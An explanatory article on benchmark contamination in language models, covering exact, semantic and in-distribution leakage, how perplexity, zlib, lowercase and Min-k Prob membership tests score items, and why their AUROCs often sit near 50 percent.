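# Why perplexity-based tests miss in-distribution benchmark contamination, and how to read an AUROC near 50 percent

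## What is benchmark contamination, and when is it "in-distribution"?

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data contains test questions or material very close to them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. For instance, GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. A question and its answer together are called a benchmark item.

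People read a benchmark score as an estimate of how the model would do on new problems of the same sort, and contamination makes that estimate unreliable. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both get 92 percent in an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by having the answers in advance. An examiner who sees only the marks can't tell which student had the answers. The problem is even harder with language models, because most developers do not publish their training data.

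*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways that benchmark items leak into training data: web crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files; blog posts and teaching materials retell its problems; training sets include benchmark-like questions and answers; and practitioners add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) distinguish two types of contamination, one in which only the question leaks and one in which the answer leaks with it.

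Whether a leak happened and how much it changed the score are separate questions. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the change using four-choice tasks, each with an answer that depended on a private fact nobody could work out from the question. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest, and compared the two on every task. Without the fact, accuracy was about 25 percent, which is chance. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, and between 3.2 and 10.3 when Singh reworded the tasks. Because the training data repeated each record 32 times, these figures do not show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. They do show that exposure alone can raise a score, even when the tasks are reworded.

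### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. The probability of a whole text x with tokens x₁ to xₙ is the product of these:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability of the text is their product, 0.09. Such products become tiny for longer texts, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead and call the sum the log-likelihood. In this example it is about −2.4 with natural logarithms. A value closer to zero means the text is more predictable to the model.

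Basic training adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the tokens of the training text more probable. The model should therefore predict a text from its training data somewhat better than if it had not trained on that text. Likelihood tests look for this effect by turning a text's token probabilities into a single score, using a different formula in each test.

### The same item, a paraphrase, and another problem of the same kind

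Suppose a benchmark contains this item: "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 29 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 19.

If the training data contained those sentences word for word, the contamination is exact.

The training data might instead have contained: "Six trays in a bakery hold eight bread rolls apiece. After customers have bought twenty-nine, what number remains?" This text has the same problem, quantities and answer as the item but shares almost no run of words with it. A training text that poses or solves the same problem in different words is a semantic duplicate of the item.

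The training data might instead have contained the problem "A gardener plants 7 rows of 9 tulips, and frost kills 14 of them. How many survive?" Its answer is 49, so memorising it would not help a model answer the question about the baker's rolls. But the model could still learn the method (multiply, then subtract) and the usual way of writing out the solution. In-distribution contamination here includes training on paraphrases and on other problems of the same kind, whether or not the tested item was also in the data.

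*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) defines the three cases formally. D_test is the benchmark, P_test is the distribution its items come from, and D_con is the suspect part of the training data.

- Exact contamination: D_con ⊆ D_test, so the training data holds copies of test items.
- Semantic-level contamination: for each x in D_test there is some x′ in D_con with the same meaning.
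- Domain-level contamination: D_con comes from P_test, at least approximately. An example is a benchmark that someone splits at random, training on one half and testing on the other.

They also measured how each case affects scores. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B (trained the finished model further) on a general instruction dataset mixed with leaked benchmark items, each included three times, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned without the leak. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 29 to 98 percent on leaked items, from 25 to 97 percent on items equivalent in meaning to leaked ones, and from 27 to 86 percent on other items from the same distribution. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 45 to 89 percent on leaked items, but only from 41 to 48 percent on other items from the same distribution. A plausible reason is that MMLU covers so many subjects that training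 on some questions teaches little about the rest. Items from the same distribution can evidently differ widely, and how much leaked items inflate scores on the others varies with the benchmark.

Researchers disagree about how to classify paraphrases of benchmark items. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination by the remedy that would have prevented it. Keeping the benchmark private would have prevented both copies and paraphrases, so they call both "direct" contamination and reserve "distributional" for new items built on a familiar pattern. That classification is sensible for deciding how to protect a benchmark. But detecting contamination from token probabilities depends on wording, so for that purpose paraphrases fit more naturally with the new items.

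*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training text as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the test item. This fairly generous definition also includes texts that pose a more general problem than the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of Olmo 3 and found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and for about 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. Developers do filter their data, mostly by looking for shared runs of words or characters, but no single published method that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicate pairs. In-distribution contamination can therefore be common even when developers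 filter their training data in the usual ways.

### Two detection questions

*DICE* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines two detection tasks for a model trained on an undisclosed dataset D. In both, the tester is given an item x from a benchmark D_E. For exact contamination detection, the tester has to decide whether x is in D. For in-distribution contamination detection, the tester has to decide whether D contains some dataset D_ID with the same distribution as D_E.

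They split the GSM8K test set into two halves of 657 items, GSM-i and GSM-ii, and had GPT-4 paraphrase the first half to make GSM-i-Syn. If a model is trained on GSM-i, the answer to both questions is yes for items from GSM-i. For items from GSM-ii and the paraphrases in GSM-i-Syn, only the answer to the in-distribution question is yes.

The second definition barely depends on x. Whether D contains data distributed like GSM8K depends only on D and GSM8K, so the answer is the same for every GSM8K item. A tester who computes a score for one item is using it as indirect evidence about whether the benchmark as a whole is contaminated.

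The definition also doesn't specify what counts as the same distribution, or how much such data is enough to count as contamination. Tu and colleagues support their choices with a plot of sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. In the plot, GSM-hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, lies near the original, while two other maths benchmarks, MATH and TabMWP, lie farther away. The plot is reasonable evidence for clear cases but little help with borderline ones.

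Taken literally, the second definition also covers some practices that are done openly. For example, Olmo 2's developers included data from GSM8K's training portion in their training mix and left other GSM8K items out. This counts as in-distribution contamination under that definition, even though nobody leaked a test item. Whether it should be called contamination depends on what the score is used for. The score may be a fine measure of skill at GSM8K-style problems, but it is a poorer measure of general mathematical reasoning.

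### Membership inference

The exact question is a case of membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Texts that were in the training data are called members, and all others non-members. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as computing a score s(x; M) for the text x and the model M, then predicting "member" if the score reaches a threshold λ. The difficulty is finding a score that is reliably higher for members.

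Likelihood tests need grey-box access, which means the tester must be able to obtain the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of a chosen text, but does not need the weights. Anyone can get these probabilities from a model they can download and run. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that commercial services typically return only generated text, which is not enough to compute a likelihood score directly.

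### AUROC as a ranking probability

Researchers test a score by applying it to cases whose status they know and checking how well it ranks them. They usually summarize the result with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half.

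For small samples, one can compute AUROC by hand. Suppose three members score 9, 6 and 5, and three non-members score 7, 5 and 2, where a higher score means "more likely a member". There are nine pairs of a member and a non-member to compare. Each cell below holds 1 if the member scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and ½ for a tie.

| | Non-member: 7 | Non-member: 5 | Non-member: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
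| Member: 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Member: 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Member: 5 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The cells add up to 6.5 out of 9, which is an AUROC of about 72 percent. The calculation uses no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing the score of 9 with 900 would not change the result.

An AUROC of 100 percent means that every positive outranks every negative. At 50 percent the score carries no ranking information: a positive comes out ahead of a negative as often as a coin lands heads. (In a small sample the figure can also drift some way from 50 by luck.)

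An AUROC well below 50 percent, unlike one near 50, means the score does order the two groups, but the wrong way round. Reversing the sign of all six scores above turns every win into a loss, so the AUROC falls from 72 to 28 percent. Likewise, flipping the sign raises an AUROC of 15 percent to 85 percent. Google's teaching page *Classification* explains that switching the labels of a reliably wrong classifier makes it better than chance, with no retraining.

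Some of the likelihood tests that Tu and colleagues tried on in-distribution contamination had AUROCs near 15 percent. They count everything below 50 percent as a failure to detect, which is right for a tester who uses the scores as intended, since the test would flag the wrong cases. An AUROC of 15 percent still contains signal, but flipping the sign of the scores helps only if the tester knows beforehand that the ranking will be reversed. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model has no labels from which to learn this.

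### Two comparisons that share a name

An AUROC needs positives and negatives, and studies of contamination choose them in two quite different ways.

The within-model comparison uses one model to score two groups of items. The positives are items the model trained on, and the negatives are items it did not. For GSM8K, Shi and colleagues compare 1,040 problems from Olmo 2's training data with 1,040 held-out ones. This directly measures whether the test can pick out the seen items. The result is trustworthy only if the two groups are otherwise alike, because simpler or more conventionally worded problems would look "seen" to a likelihood test whether or not the model had trained on them.

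The between-model comparison keeps the items the same and changes the model. Tu and colleagues use the items' scores from a contaminated model as positives and their scores from a clean model as negatives. Their clean model is LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. Differences between easy and hard items now affect both sets of scores equally, but any difference between the two models besides contamination can change the scores. The design also requires a clean counterpart, which experimenters can build but an auditor of a released model seldom has.

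The within-model and between-model AUROCs can differ for the same model. If training made every item of a benchmark easier to predict by the same amount, seen or unseen, the within-model AUROC would not change, but the between-model AUROC would rise. The answer to the in-distribution question is the same for every item in a single benchmark, so a within-model comparison is impossible there because it has no negatives to rank against. The experimenter has to take negatives from a clean model or from a different kind of problem.

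## How do the four likelihood tests score a benchmark item?

All four tests start from the log-probabilities the model assigns to an item's tokens. They differ in which tokens they count and what they compare the result with. Perplexity averages over every token, but some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. The other three tests are designed to correct for this.

### Perplexity

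For a text x with n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the mean log-probability per token with its sign flipped and the logarithm undone. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that always split its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10. Every extra token lowers the log-likelihood, so without dividing by the number of tokens, n, long items would nearly always look less familiar than short ones.

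Low perplexity counts as evidence of membership. Researchers therefore reverse its sign before computing an AUROC.

The idea behind the test is older than today's language models. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, were concerned with models trained on sensitive data such as medical records, where merely learning that a person's record was in the data can reveal a diagnosis. Their simplest attack uses the model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If the loss can never exceed some bound B, and the model's loss on an example is ℓ, the attacker guesses "non-member" with probability ℓ/B. They proved that the attack's advantage, meaning its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, is

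(average loss on new examples − average loss on training examples) / B

The difference in the brackets is the generalisation error, a standard measure of overfitting. For example, a classifier might get 99 percent of its training examples right and 84 percent of new ones, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. An attacker who guesses "member" exactly when the classifier is right catches 99 percent of members and wrongly flags 84 percent of non-members, for an advantage of 15 percentage points. If the classifier did equally well on both groups, the advantage would be zero.

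The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because the loss on a token has no upper bound, but the basic limitation still holds. A loss test can work only to the extent that a model does better on its training examples than on comparable new ones. Yeom and colleagues also showed that a model can leak membership in other ways. They altered a training algorithm so that the model still generalised well but revealed its training examples to anyone with a secret key. A failed loss test therefore does not prove that a model reveals nothing about its training data.

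A language model's loss on a text is usually the negative mean log-probability, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. Taking a logarithm preserves the order of the scores, so the loss test and the perplexity test have the same AUROC.

### Dividing by compressed length

Carlini, Tramer and colleagues (2020) found the main weakness of perplexity when they tried to recover training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 200,000 passages with the model and examined those with the lowest perplexity. Some were memorised, such as the full text of the MIT software licence. But many were not, and most of these false alarms repeated the same phrase many times. Such text is easy to predict, so it has low perplexity even if it was not in the training data.

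Their remedy was to compare the model's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text is. One such measure comes from zlib, a common file-compression program that shortens a text partly by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones. If Z(x) is the length of the text after compression, the score is

zlib score = log PPL(x) / Z(x)

A low zlib score is evidence of membership because it means the model predicts the text better than its compressed length would suggest. Suppose a passage repeating "I love you" has a log-perplexity of 0.1 and compresses to 25 bytes, while an equally long passage from an obscure manual has a log-perplexity of 0.3 and compresses to 500 bytes. Perplexity ranks the repeated phrase as the more likely member. Dividing log-perplexity by compressed size gives zlib scores of 0.004 for the phrase and 0.0006 for the manual, which ranks the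 manual first. That is the correct order if the model memorised the manual.

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) groups zlib with tests that use a second language model as a reference. These tests assume that a text in the first model's training data but not the second's should be much more probable under the first. Zlib is a convenient reference because it has no training data and so can't have memorised anything, but it is crude. It detects repetition within a text but encodes almost nothing about language or arithmetic, so it can't measure whether one word problem is more conventional than another.

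Implementations of the zlib test differ in whether they take the logarithm of the perplexity before dividing by the compressed length. Carlini and colleagues describe the score both ways, and *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (Cao, Zhang and Cheung, 2024) uses the perplexity without the logarithm. The choice can change the ranking. Suppose one text has a log-perplexity of 0.8 and a compressed length of 50 bytes, and another has 1.8 and 120 bytes. Dividing the log-perplexities gives 0.016 and 0.015, so the second text has the lower score and looks slightly more like a member. Dividing the perplexities (2.23 and 6.05) gives 0.045 and 0.050, so the first text looks more like a member.

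*Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) also tries multiplying perplexity by compressed length, on the grounds that both tend to be low when a model is confident. This reverses the original correction, since a repetitive text gets a better score for being easy to compress. In its experiments, neither the ratio nor the product improved results much.

Both versions of the ratio also divide a per-token average (perplexity) by a total (compressed length) that grows with the text. If a text doubles in length but stays equally predictable per token, its zlib score falls by up to half and it looks more like a member. This was not a problem in the GPT-2 experiment, where every passage was 256 tokens long. Benchmark items vary in length, so testers who use zlib should check that the groups they compare have similar lengths.

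### Comparing with lowercased text

The lowercase test uses the model as its own reference. The tester converts the text to lowercase, computes the perplexity again and takes the ratio:

lowercase score = PPL(x) / PPL(lowercase(x))

A low ratio counts as evidence of membership. If a model has memorised a headline or legal notice with its particular capitals, the original should be much easier to predict than the lowercased copy. If the text is easy to predict only because its content is commonplace, both versions should be fairly easy and the ratio should stay closer to 1.

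Carlini and colleagues proposed the ratio version of the lowercase test, which measures how much the exact capitals help the model. Cao and colleagues instead compute only the perplexity of the lowercased text, which they describe as removing variability due to capitalisation. This measures how predictable the words are without their capitals, so it is close to ordinary perplexity and has the same trouble with easy texts. Tu and colleagues, who used all four tests in their GSM8K experiments, call theirs "lowercase-normalized perplexity", which suggests the ratio. Results for "lowercase" are directly comparable across papers only if the papers used the same version.

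For many benchmark items, lowercasing barely changes the text that the ratio compares. The question about the baker's rolls has only two capital letters, in "A" and "How", so its lowercased copy is almost identical. A law question full of names and abbreviations would change much more, as would a Python problem with capitalised class names.

### Min-k Prob

Another drawback of perplexity is that it averages in many tokens that any competent model predicts well. After "How many rolls are", the word "left" is a good guess whether or not the model was trained on the item. But nothing earlier in the question determines that the baker sells 29 rolls, so a model that gives "29" a high probability may well have been trained on this sentence.

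Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, built a test on this idea. Their hypothesis is that an unseen text tends to contain a few outlier words with very low probabilities, and that a seen text is less likely to contain them. The test ignores the easy tokens and averages over the hard ones:

Min-k Prob(x) = (1/|S|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in S

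S is the set of the k percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The score is a mean log-probability, so it is negative or zero. Unlike in the other three tests, a high score (close to zero) counts as evidence of membership.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on a validation set, found that 20 worked best and used it throughout. Most later work also uses 20, though Cao and colleagues tried 5 and 10 as well. At k = 100, the set S contains every token and the Min-k Prob score is the negative log-perplexity, so it ranks texts exactly as perplexity does. Lowering k makes the score depend on fewer and less probable tokens.

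Min-k Prob needs no second model. Shi, Ajith and colleagues wanted this because earlier methods often calibrated against a reference model trained on similar data, which is impractical when developers do not disclose their data and training is expensive. Carlini and colleagues also tried scoring a text by its lowest perplexity in any window of 50 tokens, in case the model had memorised only part of it. Min-k Prob instead uses the tokens the model found least likely, wherever they are in the text.

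### One item, scored six ways

Suppose that a model gives the ten tokens of a short text these log-probabilities:

−0.1, −0.2, −0.1, −2.0, −0.3, −4.0, −0.1, −0.5, −0.2, −0.5

The ten tokens' log-probabilities add up to −8.0, so their mean is −0.8 and the perplexity is exp(0.8), or about 2.23. The Min-20% score is the mean log-probability of the least likely 20 percent of tokens. Here those are the two tokens at −4.0 and −2.0, so the score is −3.0.

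Now suppose the model had trained on this text, and training raised the log-probabilities of the two hardest tokens from −2.0 to −1.0 and from −4.0 to −1.5, leaving the others unchanged. The sum becomes −4.5, the mean −0.45 and the perplexity about 1.57. The Min-20% score rises to −1.25.

The other two tests need extra figures. We assume a compressed length of 50 bytes, which does not depend on the model. We also assume that training on the original helps somewhat with the lowercased copy, so the perplexity of the lowercased text is 2.50 without exposure and 2.20 with it.

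| Score | Without exposure | With exposure | Evidence of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.23 | 1.57 | Low |
| Zlib, log-perplexity ÷ bytes | 0.016 | 0.009 | Low |
| Zlib, perplexity ÷ bytes | 0.045 | 0.031 | Low |
| Lowercase, ratio | 0.89 | 0.71 | Low |
| Lowercase, lowercased text only | 2.50 | 2.20 | Low |
| Min-20% Prob | −3.0 | −1.25 | High |

Every score moves in the direction of membership, but this depends on which tokens become more predictable. If exposure had instead made the eight easier tokens perfectly predictable and left the two hard ones unchanged, the perplexity would still have dropped, to about 1.82, but the Min-20% score would have stayed at −3.0. The lowercase ratio would have stayed at 0.89 if training had lowered the perplexity of the lowercased copy from 2.50 to about 1.76, the same proportional drop as for the original.

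The Min-20% score rises by 1.75 while the mean log-probability rises by only 0.35, because the same total gain is averaged over two tokens instead of ten. But a shift raises the AUROC only if it is large compared with the score's ordinary variation between unseen items, and a score based on two tokens tends to vary more than one based on ten. The fivefold larger rise therefore doesn't mean that Min-k Prob is five times as sensitive.

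The table also shows both columns, but someone auditing a released model sees only one. A perplexity of 1.57 is neither high nor low on its own, so judging a single item requires a threshold, and choosing a sensible one requires texts that the tester already knows were or were not in the training data. To look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data, Shi, Ajith and colleagues set their threshold using excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT appeared to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023.

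### Min-K%++, a normalised variant

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, point out that the same token probability can mean different things. Suppose a model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.2. That token is the most likely one if nine others share the remaining 0.8 equally, but not if a single other token has all of it. Min-k Prob scores the token the same in both cases.

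Min-K%++ compares the token's log-probability with those of the alternatives at the same position:

token score = (log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the model, and σ is the corresponding standard deviation. In the example above, the token scores +2 when it is the most likely one and −2 when it is not. The test averages the lowest k percent of these token scores, and a high average counts as evidence of membership.

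The method is motivated by a mathematical argument about continuous data such as images, which suggests that training tends to place training examples at or near local peaks of the model's probability, so that small changes to an example make it less likely. Zhang and colleagues checked this by altering single pixels in images used to train an image-generating model. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so applying the argument to tokens is an analogy, not a proof. The method also needs more access than Min-k Prob, because the tester must have the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each position, not just for the tokens in the text.

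The added normalisation does not always help. Min-K%++ beat Min-k Prob in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Shi, Xiang and colleagues compared the two on closely matched members and non-members from Olmo 2 and found that Min-K%++ did worse, with an average AUROC of 56 percent against 66 for Min-k Prob. They suggest that the normalisation removes part of the membership signal.

### The shared assumption

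Fu and colleagues formally state the assumption behind perplexity and Min-k Prob, which is that a model gives a text a probability of at least some threshold ξ if it saw the text in training, and less than ξ if it did not. This is far too strong as a claim about all texts. A random serial number the model saw once may still be less predictable to it than a cliché-ridden sentence it never saw, and Fu and colleagues note that a text's domain and simplicity also affect its probability.

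The four tests rely on a weaker assumption, that a seen item is more predictable to the model than an unseen item of equal difficulty. Difficulty here means how hard the item would be for the same model to predict if it had not trained on it. Nobody can observe this in a released model, so two of the tests use a substitute. Zlib uses the item's compressed length, and the lowercase ratio uses the model's perplexity on the same text in lowercase. Min-k Prob does not estimate difficulty, but tries to reduce its influence by leaving out the tokens that are easiest to predict. Perplexity makes no adjustment, so it depends on the items being about equally difficult.

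Each substitute can fail. Suppose training on a hard item raised a model's mean log-probability on it from −1.2 to −0.8, while an easy item the model never saw has −0.5. Perplexity still ranks the easy item as more likely to be a member. Zlib would correct this only if the hard item's compressed length were more than 1.6 times the easy item's, and two word problems of similar length may compress about equally well. The assumption also requires the unseen item to have stayed as hard for the model as it was, which may not be true if the model trained on similar items.

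## How well do the tests recognise items the model saw word for word?

Researchers report AUROCs from about 50 percent to nearly 100 for texts that the model saw word for word, even though exact contamination should be the easiest case for a likelihood test. Training raises the probability of the same wording that the test later scores. All the AUROCs below compare seen and unseen texts within one model.

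### Inserted benchmark items and pretraining text

The first results were encouraging. When Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced Min-k Prob, they inserted benchmark examples into a model's training data and checked whether the test could find them. It did better than the older methods they tried, and they called it "consistently effective". The labels are reliable because the researchers inserted the items themselves, but the result may not carry over to models trained on far more text.

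Shi, Ajith and colleagues noted that text from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, is harder to recognise than text from fine-tuning because the model has less opportunity to memorise it. Pretraining uses a much larger dataset and shows each text only once, while fine-tuning usually goes over its data several times.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran the tests on pretraining data. They used models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 825 GiB of text. Their benchmark, MIMIR, takes members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its held-out portion. As *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) points out, the Pile was split at random, so the two groups should not differ much in topic or style. For most model sizes and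 kinds of text, the tests barely beat random guessing.

Fu and colleagues also found that the tests performed close to chance. They drew up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from each of several parts of the Pile and scored them with Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile. Perplexity and Min-k Prob had AUROCs between 48.5 and 51.4 percent on YouTube subtitles and arXiv papers, the parts with the lowest and highest average results. Other sizes of Pythia showed the same pattern. For Olmo 2 7B on two collections of computer-checked proofs, the AUROCs ranged from 47 to 54 percent.

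The perplexities that Fu and colleagues report make it clear why the ranking fails. For arXiv papers, the average was 7.9 for seen texts and 8.0 for unseen ones, with standard deviations of 3.7 and 3.6. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the AUROC would be

AUROC = Φ( (8.0 − 7.9) / √(3.7² + 3.6²) ) ≈ Φ(0.02) ≈ 51 percent

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The AUROC they measured was 50.9 percent. Seen papers were slightly easier to predict, but the difference was tiny compared with the ordinary variation from one paper to the next. With the same variation, an AUROC of 75 percent would require a gap of about 3.5 instead of 0.1.

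More elaborate methods help only somewhat. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) found that even strong attacks stay below an AUROC of 70 percent in practical settings.

### Large corpora, few passes and overlapping texts

One proposed reason is the amount of training data. A benchmark item of 1,000 bytes is roughly one part in 900 million of the Pile. Pythia's training updated the weights after about every 2 million tokens, so a 200-token item made up about a ten-thousandth of the data for a single update. Many later updates on other texts could then weaken any trace it left.

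Another possible reason is that models go over their pretraining data only once or twice, but this can't be the whole explanation. Fu and colleagues also tested BioMistral-NLU, a medical model fine-tuned on 3.6 GB of data. It made two passes over that data, only slightly more than the one and a half or so that Pythia made over the Pile. Yet on one medical dataset, RE-2012temp, perplexity had an AUROC of 99.4 percent. The Pile is nearly 250 times as large as the medical data, so corpus size is a more likely cause than the number of passes.

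But size doesn't fully explain the results either, because perplexity reached at most 60 percent on another dataset from the same fine-tuning run. The 99.4 percent may also be partly due to differences between the first dataset's training and test portions, which need not be random samples of the same material.

Duan, Suri and colleagues also pointed out that the line between members and non-members can be blurred. For example, a held-out web page might consist mostly of a software licence that appears on thousands of other pages. The page counts as a non-member because it was not in the training data, but the model has seen nearly all of its wording. A test that gives the page a high score is penalised for recognising text the model saw.

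MIMIR removes only the worst of these cases. Its filter drops a candidate non-member if more than 80 percent of the candidate's runs of 13 consecutive tokens also appear in the training data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues note that the overlap still exceeded 30 percent in every kind of text measured. Some of MIMIR's near-chance results may therefore come from unreliable labels as well as weak tests.

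### A comparison matched for wording, date and quality

In October 2026, Shi, Xiang and colleagues published OLMo-Detect, a benchmark meant to remove such doubts. They built it on Olmo 2, whose developers released the data for all three stages of training: pretraining, mid-training (a shorter stage on selected text) and post-training (which teaches the model to follow instructions and give better answers). The researchers could therefore search the whole corpus for any candidate non-member.

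They first collected the non-members from the same sources as the training data, using either held-out files or material Olmo 2's developers had not used. They kept a text only if less than 20 percent of its 13-token runs appeared anywhere in the training data. The texts they kept had an average overlap of 5.3 percent.

Developers often discard text that falls below a quality threshold, so unused material can be of lower quality than used material. For such sources, Shi, Xiang and colleagues chose non-members just below the threshold and members just above it. For web pages, Olmo 2's developers set the threshold at a quality score of 0.01811, and the non-members average 0.01809. This makes the comparison fair, but the members are among the lowest-quality pages Olmo 2 trained on.

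They then searched for the set of members that best matched the non-members. Starting from a random selection, a program proposed 10 million swaps between chosen and unchosen texts. It mostly kept swaps that brought the two groups closer in word frequency and, where the texts had dates, in date. Both groups had to contain the same number of texts and almost exactly the same number of tokens.

Finally, they checked the match with a blind baseline, a classifier that predicts membership from the text alone without consulting the model. It used only the words in each text, and its AUROC was between 48 and 52 percent for every kind of data. Differences in vocabulary therefore can't explain a much higher AUROC for a likelihood test. (In a deliberately mismatched version of the benchmark, AUROCs shifted by up to 42 points.)

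Averaged over four model sizes and all three training stages, perplexity had an AUROC of 65 percent, zlib 68, the lowercase test 63 and Min-k Prob 66. Zlib was the best of the 15 methods that needed no labelled examples, most of which are newer and more complicated than zlib. The best method trained on labelled members and non-members also reached only 68 percent. This suggests that detection is limited mainly by how much of a trace training leaves, and less by the choice of formula.

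The results behind these averages differ greatly between kinds of data. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over model sizes, and the average number of times each member occurs in the training data.

| Kind of data | Copies | Perplexity | Zlib | Lowercase | Min-k Prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 1.1 | 48 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Web pages about maths | 1 | 53 | 59 | 60 | 56 |
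| Program code | 1 | 59 | 64 | 60 | 61 |
| General web pages | 9 | 64 | 64 | 63 | 61 |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 6 | 59 | 65 | 53 | 60 |
| GSM8K problems | 6 | 89 | 91 | 85 | 89 |

For academic papers, the four tests do no better than they did on the Pile, even though the overlap is now much lower, so overlapping non-members can't be the main reason they fail there. The tests detect web pages only weakly, and because the final test has 134 pages on each side, chance could move those figures by several points.

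GSM8K is the exception. Shi, Xiang and colleagues call a method effective if its overall AUROC is at least 60 percent, and the effective methods average 88 percent on GSM8K. On the 13B and 32B models (13 and 32 billion parameters), perplexity reaches 98 percent and zlib 99 percent. The result also holds for the newer Olmo 3, which trained on the same GSM8K problems. On its 7B model zlib reaches 98 percent, and on its 32B model 100 percent after rounding.

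An AUROC in the sixties is of limited use for judging individual items. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of non-members, random guessing would catch 5 percent of members. At the same threshold, zlib catches 13 percent of the members from pretraining and 41 percent of those from mid-training, which include the GSM8K problems.

### Fine-tuning with a known number of copies

Olmo 2's developers decided how often each text appeared, so OLMo-Detect can't vary repetition alone. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) varied it experimentally using three small Pythia models, the largest of which has 410 million parameters.

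Sela took 500 GSM8K problems and used 300 as ordinary training data, 100 as contamination and 100 as clean problems for comparison. The contaminated problems went into the fine-tuning data once, five times or ten times. Training made three passes over the data, so the model saw each contaminated problem 3, 15 or 30 times.

Sela also varied how much of the model could change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. For the largest model, these matrices add about 0.2 percent to the parameter count at rank 8 and about 6 percent at rank 256.

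The table shows how often perplexity classified GSM8K problems correctly for the largest model. These figures are accuracies, not AUROCs.

| Fine-tuning method | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 58% | 63% | 78% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Min-k Prob did about as well as perplexity, never differing from it by more than 2 points on GSM8K. More copies and more trainable parameters both made exposure easier to detect, and each could partly make up for a lack of the other.

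Accuracy depends on a threshold, so it can't be read as an AUROC. An accuracy of 100 percent implies an AUROC of 100 percent, because some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. An accuracy of 75 percent corresponds to an AUROC of about 83 percent if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, but other shapes give other values.

Sela used the "optimal" threshold for each test, which makes the weaker results look better than they are. If that means the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same 200 problems, a score with no predictive value would get about 54 percent right on average, and would reach 58 or 59 percent about one time in twenty. The 58 percent for a single copy with rank-8 LoRA is therefore weak evidence that the test detected anything, but chance can't plausibly explain the 75 percent for rank 256.

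The setting is also much more favourable to detection than pretraining is. The contaminated problems made up a quarter of the fine-tuning examples even with a single copy of each, and more than three quarters with ten copies. The experiment is therefore a good guide to fine-tuning a small model on leaked test items, but a poor guide to pretraining on a web crawl that includes a benchmark page.

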